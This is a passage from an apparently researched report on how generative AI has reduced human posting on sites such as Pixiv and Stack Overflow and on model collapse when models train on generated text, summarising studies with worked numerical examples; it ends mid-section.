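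In stock photography, competition from AI pictures appears to have caused most of the harm to creators. Peukert's report to the European Parliament describes Goldberg and Lam's study of an online marketplace, where many sellers of AI pictures entered and increased variety, quality and sales, while the output of human-made pictures fell sharply. Weaker sellers of human-made pictures were the most likely to leave, so the number of these pictures probably fell more than their total value did.

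### Illustrators who lost viewers

Pixiv, a Japanese website for manga- and anime-style drawings, provides the best evidence on competition. In October 2022 Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at that style. By November, 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4 per cent of new comics. The generator gave slightly different results each time, which matters little for a single picture but is a serious problem for comics, where characters must look the same in every panel.

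*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) used this difference to compare about 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the generator appeared. The two groups' uploads had moved together until then. Over the next six months, illustrators uploaded 10.1 per cent less than they would have if their uploads had kept following the same trend as the comic artists'. If comic artists also posted less because of AI, the true effect on illustrators was larger.

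Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the established artists went on to post mainly AI pictures. Newcomers produced most of the AI work, and those who made illustrations with AI posted about 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator.

Two findings suggest that artists uploaded less because they lost viewers. Established illustrators' posts received fewer bookmarks, which Pixiv users add to save pictures and artists rely on to attract paying subscribers. Artists also cut their uploads more when AI users had flooded their favourite subject, such as Pokémon. A principled objection to AI training doesn't easily explain that difference, since it would give artists much the same reason to stop whatever they drew. The illustrators most exposed to AI also adapted by avoiding the labels that AI users favoured and drawing characters from a wider range of series.

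It is less clear whether artists who earn money from their art cut back more, because the result depends on the comparison group. Kim and colleagues classed artists as commercial if most of their posts linked to a shop or a paid subscription. Commercial illustrators uploaded 14.3 per cent less relative to commercial comic artists, while other illustrators uploaded 9.4 per cent less relative to other comic artists. But commercial comic artists increased their uploads by about 12 per cent relative to other comic artists. When compared with non-commercial comic artists instead, commercial illustrators uploaded only about 4 per cent less.

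The Pixiv figure is probably a better guide to ordinary creators than the 22 per cent from DeviantArt or the 40 per cent from Unsplash. Kim and colleagues had data on every artist on Pixiv and found that the top 1 per cent by number of uploads cut back far more than the rest. Studies that focus on popular or productive artists are therefore likely to overstate the general fall. But six months is a short time, and image generators have improved a lot since March 2023.

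### What carries over from pictures to text

Paid writers should be less likely to withhold work in protest at AI than photographers on Unsplash, who gave up no sales by uploading less. A novelist who refuses to publish loses her income, and a reporter cannot keep an article from the newspaper that pays her wages. Many authors object to AI as strongly as the photographers did, yet the number of human-written books has not fallen. Paid writers are more likely to put their work behind a paywall or demand a licence fee than to stop publishing. Bloggers and others who publish for free can stop without losing income.

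Competition for viewers should carry over to writing more readily, since readers' time is also limited. The protection that comic artists had may not carry over, because it came from a weakness in one early image generator, and the spread of AI in e-books suggests that length and consistency do little to protect authors. Reporters who uncover new facts have stronger protection, because a model cannot generate a fact that nobody has recorded.

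Writers have also taken up AI far more than Pixiv's artists did. About 10 per cent of established authors' recent books contained detected AI, whereas fewer than 0.5 per cent of established artists switched to it. The loss of human-made pictures came mainly from artists making fewer of them, but some of the loss of human text will come from writers who publish as much as before and let a model draft part of it. A count of new titles by established authors would miss that loss.

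Some kinds of output also respond faster than others. An illustrator can post several drawings in a month, so a fall in interest shows quickly in the number of uploads. A book or newspaper investigation takes much longer, so a drop in production may not show in the figures for years.

If the Pixiv result applied to text, about 90 per cent of works would still be written despite the loss of readers, slightly more than the 83 per cent in the middle case of the earlier forecast. But only 2.3 per cent of the Pixiv illustrators were commercial by Kim and colleagues' definition. Most of those who cut back posted mainly for an audience, so their behaviour is better evidence about bloggers and hobby writers than about people who write for a living.

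## Public writing by unpaid contributors since 2022

Programmers who answer strangers' questions on forums give their answers away, so they have no sales to lose. They may write to build a reputation, to return help they once received, or because they enjoy having readers. Piracy research is a poor guide to their behaviour because it measures what happens when people get free copies of something on sale.

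On a forum, one person's question gives another person a reason to write. When someone asks a chatbot instead, neither the question nor its answers are posted. This loss can also lead to further losses. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* that as users leave, the remaining contributors get less help and company in return, which may weaken their motivation to keep sharing.

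The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers have asked and answered questions since 2008. It keeps a dated public record of its posts and the votes on them. AI developers have used its text for training, and forum answers were among the most useful kinds of text in Wettig and colleagues' experiments.

### How much of the fall ChatGPT caused

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it, to estimate what would have happened without the release. Two are programming sites in Russian and Chinese, included because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two cover university and research mathematics, which early versions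 of ChatGPT handled badly.

Over the six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had 15 per cent fewer posts than expected from trends on the comparison sites, and the gap had reached about 25 per cent by the end of April 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat this as a minimum because some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions on ChatGPT, which probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too.

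In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) compared the 50 most popular topics on Stack Overflow with the same topics a year earlier and found a marked fall in questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that posting fell by roughly 20 per cent within 15 weeks. Burtch and colleagues also used traffic to other popular websites to predict visits to Stack Overflow. Actual visits were 12 per cent lower than predicted, a difference of about a million people a day.

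Quinn and Gutt (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking*, studied Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. They found that casual users, who had seldom posted before, asked about 18 per cent fewer questions.

These studies agree fairly well despite their different methods, so a general slump is unlikely to explain the fall. However, they cover only the early period. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could not extend their comparison because comparable chatbots later became available in Russia and China and improved at mathematics. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead projected the earlier trend forward. By November 2025, the number of questions on 30 programming languages was about 80 per cent below that projection.

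### Fewer than 1,000 questions a month

KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German technology site, gives monthly totals from Stack Overflow's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

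The database omits deleted questions. Moderators and users have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall is probably steeper.

Monthly questions fell by about 206,000, and nearly half of that drop, about 98,000, came over more than eight years before ChatGPT. The rest took less than four years. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, weekly posts, including both questions and answers, fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, or roughly 7,000 a year. At that pace, they would have reached zero in about 2031.

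Some causes of the earlier decline probably continued after 2022. Many programmers blame moderators who quickly closed questions as duplicates and were harsh to beginners. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* adds that around 2020 developers began joining programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking was easier. But the later decline was more abrupt than any part of the earlier one, and it coincided with rapid adoption of AI. In surveys described in Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent in 2025.

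The company disputes that the site is dying. Its head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. This is a fair point about the existing answers, which are still online, but it does not apply to new material, since 969 questions a month add very little.

### Harder questions, but fewer of them

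ChatGPT replaced good questions as well as trivial or badly written ones, which makes the loss more serious. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues judged quality by the votes that posts received in their first five weeks, and found no change in the share of questions with negative scores or in the ratings of answers.

By other measures, the remaining questions became harder. Burtch and colleagues found more long words in them, a crude sign of complexity. Quinn and Gutt found that casual users' questions became more complex and more novel, while those of frequent users did not change. Quinn and Gutt suggest, in a summary by Rotterdam School of Management (2025), that casual users take their easy questions to ChatGPT and bring only the difficult ones to the site.

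Han and colleagues used a language model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty, after checking its judgements against those of four people. Basic questions fell from a third of the total before ChatGPT to about 7 per cent three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent. These results are compatible with the stable votes, because an easy question can get many votes if many people have the same problem.

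If the Python shares applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell by 86 per cent, from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, even though their share of all questions rose. On the same assumption, the number of basic questions fell by 99 per cent, from about 37,000 to fewer than 300.

The losses were largest where models already had the most text to learn from. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found steeper falls for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript. In Han and colleagues' data, the decline in easy questions was almost entirely in well-documented topics, while rare topics gained share. This should limit the damage to future models, since existing text contains plenty of answers to common Python problems. That text helps less with new software, for which people now produce hardly any such material, according to KIberblick.

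### Askers, answerers and newcomers

Studies disagree about which users stopped contributing. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts asking questions were older on average after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that newer users had left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by 8 per cent among first-time users, about 22 per cent among people with between one and 100 earlier posts, and 15 per cent among the most experienced users. The findings may differ partly because Burtch and colleagues looked at people who asked questions, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also counted answers, and experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions.

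Kim, Vitale and colleagues separated asking from answering on Stack Overflow by classifying people according to what they did in the year before ChatGPT. Habitual askers posted fewer questions, and habitual answerers posted fewer answers. The askers also began posting more answers, which increasingly resembled the ones ChatGPT gave to the same questions. The people who had posted the questions accepted a smaller share of these answers than before. Stack Overflow had banned generated answers within a week of ChatGPT's release, but some of the remaining text is probably AI-assisted or generated.

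The most respected contributors may be leaving fastest. A University of Auckland study followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). TechRadar's *Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival* attributes this to contributors feeling unrewarded for their effort when AI offers the same solutions faster.

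A study of seven Stack Exchange sites found that committed regulars barely changed their behaviour, according to SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026). But on the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half. Many expert contributors started by asking basic questions, so losing newcomers would reduce the number of answers only gradually, as fewer of them become experts.

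### Wikipedia and Reddit

Wikipedia relies on its readers, some of whom become editors. Kim, Vitale and colleagues cite research finding that page views and edits fell more for articles that closely overlapped with ChatGPT's answers. Han and colleagues describe the pattern as stagnating growth, also strongest for material AI can easily supply. Both compare kinds of article, so they show the direction of the effect but not how much readership or editing Wikipedia has lost overall.

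The evidence on new Wikipedia editors describes their experiences rather than their numbers. In interviews that Kim, Vitale and colleagues summarise, experienced editors said they used generative AI to write about new topics. Newcomers who tried it had their edits rejected for breaking Wikipedia's guidelines. If this is common, AI may increase the output of established editors while doing little to bring in new ones.

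Burtch and colleagues found no decline in posting in Reddit's discussion communities for programming topics, even for topics where Stack Overflow lost many questions. They attribute the difference to social ties, since developers use Reddit to talk to people as well as to get answers. Their data end in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, so the study cannot show whether posting held steady after that.

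Later research, also cited by Kim, Vitale and colleagues, found that newcomers to Reddit posted more in communities about factual topics. AI may make it easier for them to write there, so some of the extra posts could be written with AI help. Experts contributed less in some communities with many loyal members, so social ties did not protect every kind of contribution.

### Why Gans expects better contributions

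Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, argues that AI is unlikely to cut off its own supply of training data in this way. His model is based on Stack Overflow and centers on a free-rider problem, in which contributors would prefer that someone else do the work.

Suppose an answer is worth 10 units to the site's users. Each contributor cares about those users and gains 7 when anyone answers. The person who answers gains another 1.5 in satisfaction or reputation, but loses 2 in effort plus a personal amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Contributors see the question one at a time, and each can answer it or leave it for the next person. Each delay makes the eventual answer worth 10 per cent less.

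Contributors have a reason to leave the question to others, because they still gain the 7 if someone else answers. With these numbers, people answer only if their personal cost is 2 or less. Someone whose personal cost is exactly 2 gains 4.5 by answering (7 + 1.5 − 2 − 2) and can expect the same by waiting, since each later contributor has a one-in-five chance of answering.

If the model also includes an AI system that immediately answers any question with a personal cost of up to 1, and everyone tries it before posting, only harder questions reach the site. The next contributor is then less likely to answer, so waiting becomes less attractive. Contributors accept personal costs of up to about 2.5, at which answering and waiting are each worth about 4. Together, AI and people answer questions with personal costs from 0 to 2.5, compared with 0 to 2 for people alone. Gans concludes that the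 range of training data expands and its overall quality rises.

However, the human part of that range narrows. People used to answer when the cost was between 0 and 2 and now answer when it is between 1 and 2.5, so each contributor's chance of answering falls from 20 to 15 per cent. Gans's equations imply a fall in general, not just with these numbers. Contributors accept harder questions only because other people have become less likely to answer, so the human share must fall. His model therefore predicts fewer human-written answers, to harder questions, which is roughly what happened on Stack Overflow.

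Contributors write nothing if AI can answer every question they would have answered. Gans considers this harmless because users still get their answers. That is true for existing problems, but an AI trained on old answers may fail on problems with newer software.

Paying contributors would help less than one might expect. A payment makes each person more willing to answer, but it also gives them more reason to wait, because others become more likely to answer later.

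### A forum that empties

*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, using a model in which an AI system competes with a forum. The forum is more useful when more people use it, and the AI becomes less useful the longer it goes without retraining. In each round, people tend to choose whichever served users better in the previous round.

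In the paper's worked example, a newly trained AI is worth 3 units to each user and loses half its value every round. The forum is worth 1 unit to each user if everyone uses it, and proportionately less as people leave. Everyone starts out using the AI, and its developer never retrains it.

| Round | Share using the AI | Value of the AI | Value of the forum | Average benefit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
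| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.50 | 0.05 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 38% | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

Without the AI, everyone would use the forum and gain 1 in each round. With it, people gain less than 1 per round from the third round on, and after the sixth their cumulative gain is also lower. They would all benefit from returning to the forum together, but one person gains little by returning alone.

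A developer can prevent this by retraining the AI, but training costs money. In the example, the most profitable plan is to train in seven of 20 rounds, which leaves users better off than with the forum alone. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that in other cases the most profitable plan leaves users worse off overall. They compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic planning, where a new road can make everyone's journey longer.

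Their model assumes that retraining always restores the AI's full value, even if almost nobody has been writing on the forum. It therefore leaves out the harm from a shortage of new training data, which would add to the harm from an ageing AI and an emptier forum. However, chatbots can now fetch recent pages between training runs, which slows the ageing as long as somebody has written those pages.

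The two models differ mainly in whether a contributor's reward depends on how many other people use the site. Gans holds the reward fixed, so a contributor has the same reason to answer a hard question after the easy ones have gone. In Taitler and Ben-Porat's model, each person who leaves makes the forum less useful to those who stay. Gans acknowledges that his result could fail if fewer users remain to award reputation points, if contributors resent supplying commercial AI firms, or if the site loses so much advertising income that it closes.

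Stack Overflow's record partly supports Taitler and Ben-Porat's assumption. Habitual answerers wrote less, and advanced questions fell by an estimated 86 per cent, far more than if the site had lost only easy questions. But AI also became able to answer many advanced questions. In Gans's model, that would cause the same fall without harming users. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing whether people still get good answers on the site to questions that chatbots get wrong. Kim, Vitale and colleagues found that askers accepted a larger share of habitual answerers' replies in the year after ChatGPT's release, so the forum still worked then for those who used it.

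### Questions asked in private

Some of the missing text still exists in private, because people who once posted their questions publicly now type them into a chatbot, and the company that runs it may keep the conversation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe this as a shift of knowledge from public to private ownership. The company can learn from its users' questions and reactions, as far as its terms and the law allow, while rival developers cannot. That may strengthen the lead of firms that already have many users.

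When a software update broke a programmer's app, someone on Stack Overflow who had already run into the bug might explain the cause. Others could vote on the explanation, correct it, or add that it no longer applied to a later version. Anyone with the same problem could find the discussion years later, and any AI developer could collect it for training.

When a programmer asks a chatbot for help instead of posting on a forum, the chatbot's operator gets her description of the problem, her code and her response to each suggestion. If a suggestion works, the conversation may record that too. The conversation could be more useful than a forum thread for some kinds of training, because it shows which attempts failed. It also replaces the forum as a record of what people are struggling with.

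The conversation does not replace the stranger's answer, however. Only the programmer's messages are human-written, since the chatbot generates the suggestions. If none of the suggestions works and she finds the cause herself by reading the code, she has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. The operator then has a record of the problem but not of its solution, which is what a future model would most need.

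Nobody outside the company can check a conversation with a chatbot either, so a wrong answer that seemed to work may go uncorrected. Programmers may also be sharing less of what they learn with others on GitHub, where developers store and discuss code. *Coding Alone?* found that individual developers' output there had become less closely tied to their public comments, reviews and other exchanges. A programmer can therefore finish more work while leaving less explanation for other people, or for models trained on public text.

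## What training on generated text does to models

If people write less and models write more, later models will train partly on text that earlier models wrote. This can lead to model collapse, a gradual loss of diversity and accuracy. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes two stages. A model first forgets the rare cases in the original data. Later, its output varies much less and bears little resemblance to that data.

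"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" traces the damage to three kinds of error that add up over generations of models. Any sample leaves some things out, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model. Sampling error affects even a perfect model, so simple arithmetic can show it.

### A hundred heights, copied a hundred times

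Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 adults, fits a normal distribution (the bell curve) to them, and discards the measurements. She then draws 100 new heights from the curve, fits a second curve to those, and repeats the process.

Each curve has an average and a variance, which measures how widely the heights spread. The simplest way to estimate the variance is to add up the squared distances from the sample's own average and divide by 100. This comes out slightly too small, because a sample lies closer to its own average than to the true one. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of 0.99 each round:

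expected variance after k rounds = 0.99^k × original variance.

After 100 rounds, about 37 per cent of the variance is left. If the average height was originally 170 centimetres and the standard deviation 10, about one person in 740 was taller than two metres. With the same average and 37 per cent of the variance, about one in three million would be.

Statisticians usually correct a variance estimated from 100 heights by dividing by 99 instead of 100. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the average variance across runs then stays level, but the variance in every run still tends to zero. Individual runs shrink because the changes multiply, so a 10 per cent rise followed by a 10 per cent fall leaves 99 per cent of the original variance. A few runs with a very large variance keep the average up, while the typical run keeps only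 about 36 per cent of its variance after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for this reason that average error is a poor test of collapse.

Suresh and colleagues find that the number of rounds before the variance vanishes grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. With a million heights in each round, the variance would take about a million rounds to vanish.

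### Words that occur once

Even a large sample can lose things that are rare within it. In language, these include the name of a village, a dialect word, a drug's side effect that one doctor described, and the reason a water company raised its charges.

Suresh and colleagues also study the simplest possible language model, which records only how often each word occurs. In every round the model writes a new text as long as the last one, and the next model is trained on that text. A word that occurs once has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the next text, and if it is absent, no later model can recover it. By their formula, such a word has a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds. The chance is 82 per cent for a word that occurs ten times and almost 100 per cent for one that occurs 100 times.

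Common knowledge therefore lasts a very long time, while knowledge from a single source can disappear within a few generations of models. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare cases matter for understanding complex systems and often concern marginalised groups.

### When generated text replaces the original

The experiment that made model collapse famous used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. Shumailov and colleagues trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each passage of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial data set as large as the original. The next model trained only on that artificial set and produced another to replace it, and so on.

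The damage was measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text badly. The original training on the articles had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text then raised it, though later models still did far better than a model with no training on the articles.

The generated text deteriorated more visibly. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a muddled account of church architecture. The fifth generation after it produced a long list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers penalised repetition, the models produced worse continuations and perplexity doubled.

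Two features of the experiment made collapse more likely. The models used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so favours predictable text. Training also left out the original articles after the first round. In a second version, which included a random 10 per cent of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

### When the original stays

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the effect of keeping old training data when adding generated text. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, the next model trained only on this new collection, and in the other it trained on the new collection plus all the earlier data.

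Error rose with every round of training when generated text replaced the earlier data. When the earlier data was kept, error stayed level or fell slightly, whatever the size of the model. Models trained on growing collections of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger amount of text does not explain why error did not rise.

They also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If every round adds the same amount of data, the error relative to the first model is

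1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The total stays finite because round n supplies only one part in n of the training data, and its effect on squared error is the square of that. The table compares this with the alternatives, including one in which every round adds new real data.

| Round | Generated data replace the old | Ever larger generated sets replace the old | Generated data join the old | New real data join the old |
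|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | about 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | about 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | about 0.01 |

The results in the fourth column look better than those in the second, but a developer who ignored the generated data would have stayed at 1. In this theory, generated data never improve on the original data. The fifth column shows what developers would lose if new human writing stopped, provided they still need it.

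The language experiment is also limited because its "original" text, TinyStories, was itself generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories are at a kindergarten reading level and contain few of the rare words and facts that collapse removes first. In a parallel test with photographs of faces, by contrast, error kept rising slowly even when the original photographs stayed in the training data, and the generated faces lost small details such as glasses.

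### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some are based on a rise in the model's average error, whether by any amount, catastrophically or without limit. Others are based on changes in the distribution of the output, such as the loss of rare cases or the appearance of things that no real text contains. Another is that additional data help less than they used to.

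Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In a study of generated faces, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought collapse had been avoided because error had stopped rising.

Researchers still disagree about model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. By that definition, keeping the original data does not prevent collapse in linear regression. After ten rounds, the error is 1.55, about fifteen times what it would be with natural data.

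Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error, because real developers keep their old data and add to it. Meta, for example, trained the first version of Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and the third on 15 trillion. They also calculate that people could train trillions of word-counting models before noticing the approach of total collapse, the point at which only one word is left. But rare words vanish far sooner, and Schaeffer and colleagues predict that models will lose some rare material, though they cannot say how much or how fast. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the study that kept the original data, so the paper partly defends earlier work.

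### Whether one per cent is enough

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier result, that generated data can cause collapse when they make up as little as 1 per cent of the training set. They again use linear regression, but they fix the generated share and let the total amount of data grow. Ordinary error then shrinks towards zero, and what remains is approximately

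extra error = (generated share)² × mismatch,

where the mismatch measures how far the generated data depart from the real data. More data cannot remove this remainder unless the generated share also falls towards zero. That is what Dohmatob and colleagues mean by strong collapse.

With a 1 per cent share of generated data, however, the remainder is one ten-thousandth of what it would be with generated data alone. At 24 per cent, the share of web pages that Visokay and colleagues estimated to contain AI text, it is about 6 per cent. A small share does limit improvement, as Dohmatob and colleagues argue, but the remainder is so small that it would matter only to a developer who had removed nearly every other source of error. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats the warning that a small proportion can induce collapse, which is true only if collapse is defined as a limit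 of this kind.

The formula also applies beyond AI text, because Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data. Badly translated or outdated human writing would therefore set a limit in the same way, and developers have always trained on some of both.

Larger models may not escape the problem. In a theory by Dohmatob and colleagues, poor generated data generally harms larger models more until they pass a certain size relative to the data, after which they become more robust. The researchers found support for their results in small language models trained on a mixture of stories.

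### Text that developers generate on purpose

Developers also generate training text deliberately, and this has often helped. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to three billion parameters on different mixtures of web text and generated text. They produced the generated text by having the language model Mistral 7B rewrite web pages, either in clear prose like Wikipedia's or as questions and answers, and write new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web.

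| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web text | Reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Rewritten pages only | No significant gain, and worse for larger models |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web text | Worse |
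| Textbooks only | Much worse |

The rewritten pages resemble assisted text, since a person supplied the facts and a model supplied the wording. The textbooks are generated text in the strict sense. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that a web full of human reports polished by a model would harm future models much less than a web full of articles a model made up. Every kind of generated text also worked better mixed with ordinary web text than alone.

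Part of the gain from rewriting probably came from cleaning up low-quality text. Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text, and they describe the rewriting as similar to aggressive filtering. A developer who had already removed the worst pages might gain less. They also studied only one round of rewriting, so they did not test what happens when a model trained on such a mixture rewrites the pages for the next model.

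Commercial developers use both methods. Microsoft's Phi models relied heavily on textbook-style text, and Kang and colleagues note that Phi-4's developers acknowledged the drawbacks of such text, including weak grounding in facts. Meta has described a separate stage of training on generated reasoning exercises.

Generated data are safest when something outside the model can check them. A developer can run generated programs or compare mathematical answers with known solutions, and keep only the attempts that pass. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes one such process. In each round, a model proposes new practice questions, the system selects some that target the model's weaknesses, and a strong labeller supplies verified answers. The system keeps all verified data from every round, and trains each new model from the same base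 model rather than from its predecessor.

The checking adds information the model did not have. There is no similar check for much of what people write. A generated article about water charges can be fluent and wrong, and a developer could discover the error only by asking somebody who had looked into the charges.

### Finding generated text among the rest

According to *SynthSentry* (2026), most remedies for collapse assume that the developer controls the process, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels for it. Someone who collects pages from the open web usually has none of these advantages.

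The amount of AI text a developer collects depends heavily on the source. Visokay and colleagues found it more than twice as often in the least-connected part of the web as on the most central sites, and Reimers and Waldfogel detected it in most new e-books on Amazon. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) cite studies that found AI text in Wikipedia, American newspapers and scientific papers.

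All these estimates rely on detectors, which miss some AI text and flag some human text. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of pages with AI text and wrongly flags 2 per cent of human pages. If 240 out of 1,000 pages contain AI text, the detector removes 192 of them, along with 15 human pages. Of the 793 pages left, 48, or 6 per cent, contain AI text. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, cutting the share from 24 to 6 per cent reduces the extra error about sixteenfold, so an imperfect filter can be well worth using.

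The same detector works badly where AI text is rare. If only ten of the 1,000 pages contain it, the detector catches eight and wrongly flags about 20 human pages, so most of the pages it removes are human writing. Counting the flagged pages would also overestimate the amount of AI text, giving about 28 pages instead of ten. Researchers who know the error rates can correct the count, but a developer can't use that correction to tell which flagged pages are human.

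Detectors probably don't make these mistakes at random. They are most likely to flag formulaic human writing and to miss generated text that reads like a person's. If a reporter spends two days on a story and has a model tidy the prose, a strict filter would discard the new facts along with the model's wording. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that developers would do better to keep such an article.

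Developers can instead select text by source and date. Shumailov and colleagues recall that when people mass-produced poor articles to attract searches, Google responded by favouring sites it considered trustworthy. The first developers to collect the web have an advantage because they hold copies from before 2022. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise say that the leading laboratories need no special effort to preserve human text. Neither method finds new human writing on obscure sites, where AI text is most common.

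Another approach keeps generated text in the training data but changes how models train on it. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a method that skips words the model already predicts with high confidence, on the assumption that these are the most likely signs of generated text. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much generated data before collapse began. The method delays collapse but doesn't restore rare words that the generated text left out.

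### How sensible choices can make a model worse

Baumann and colleagues ask why people would keep using AI if their use degraded it. They imagine pairs of people who work together and share the benefit. Each person can do their half of the work unaided, have an AI do it, or do nothing.

In one of their examples, unaided work takes a person 2 units of effort and gives each partner a benefit of 2.25. AI work takes 1.5 units and is just as good at first. If everyone works unaided, each person receives 4.5 in benefits for 2 units of effort, a net gain of 2.5.

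The first person to switch to AI saves 0.5 and loses nothing, so others switch too. As more AI text enters the training data, the AI's work gets worse. Once half the population uses it, AI work gives each partner only 1.75, and the saving in effort no longer outweighs the lost quality. People then have no reason to switch in either direction, and everyone averages a net gain of 2.25, less than before AI existed.

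Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare when some people still work unaided in the final mixture. These people do the same work with the same effort as before, but some of their partners now contribute lower-quality AI work, so they are worse off. The mixture lasts only if AI users do no better than those who work unaided, so everyone is worse off.

The result is different for tasks that people would skip without AI, and for tasks where AI text seldom returns to the training data. The table uses the costs from the example. The benefit of unaided work is slightly lower for the tasks that people would skip.

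| Task | Example in the paper | Outcome with AI | Net gain without AI | Net gain with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth doing unaided, strong collapse | Journalism, fiction | Half use AI, half work unaided | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Worth doing unaided, weak collapse | Medical diagnosis | Everyone uses AI | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Not worth doing unaided, strong collapse | Personal websites | A quarter use AI, the rest do nothing | 0 | 0.375 |
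| Not worth doing unaided, weak collapse | Transcription | Everyone uses AI | 0 | 1.6 |

Someone who uses AI to transcribe meetings, where it helps, may, out of habit, also use it for work where widespread use degrades it. Baumann and colleagues show that if people work the same way on both kinds of task, spending more time on transcription can increase the overall loss.

The theory assumes collapse rather than measuring it. In the theory, the AI's quality falls in direct proportion to the share of people who use it, with no filtering and no store of older text. In practice, a developer whose new model turned out worse could keep offering the previous one, which would limit the fall in quality, although the older model would gradually go out of date. The theory also assumes that AI work is never better than unaided human work, which is doubtful for many tasks. It is therefore most useful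 for explaining why users won't correct the problem themselves if it occurs. Each person who switches to the AI saves their own effort, while the damage to the AI affects everyone.

### The curse of precision

Filters and archives protect against model-written text. They help less if people write their own text but increasingly take their ideas from the same model. Dai and colleagues call one version of this problem the "curse of precision".

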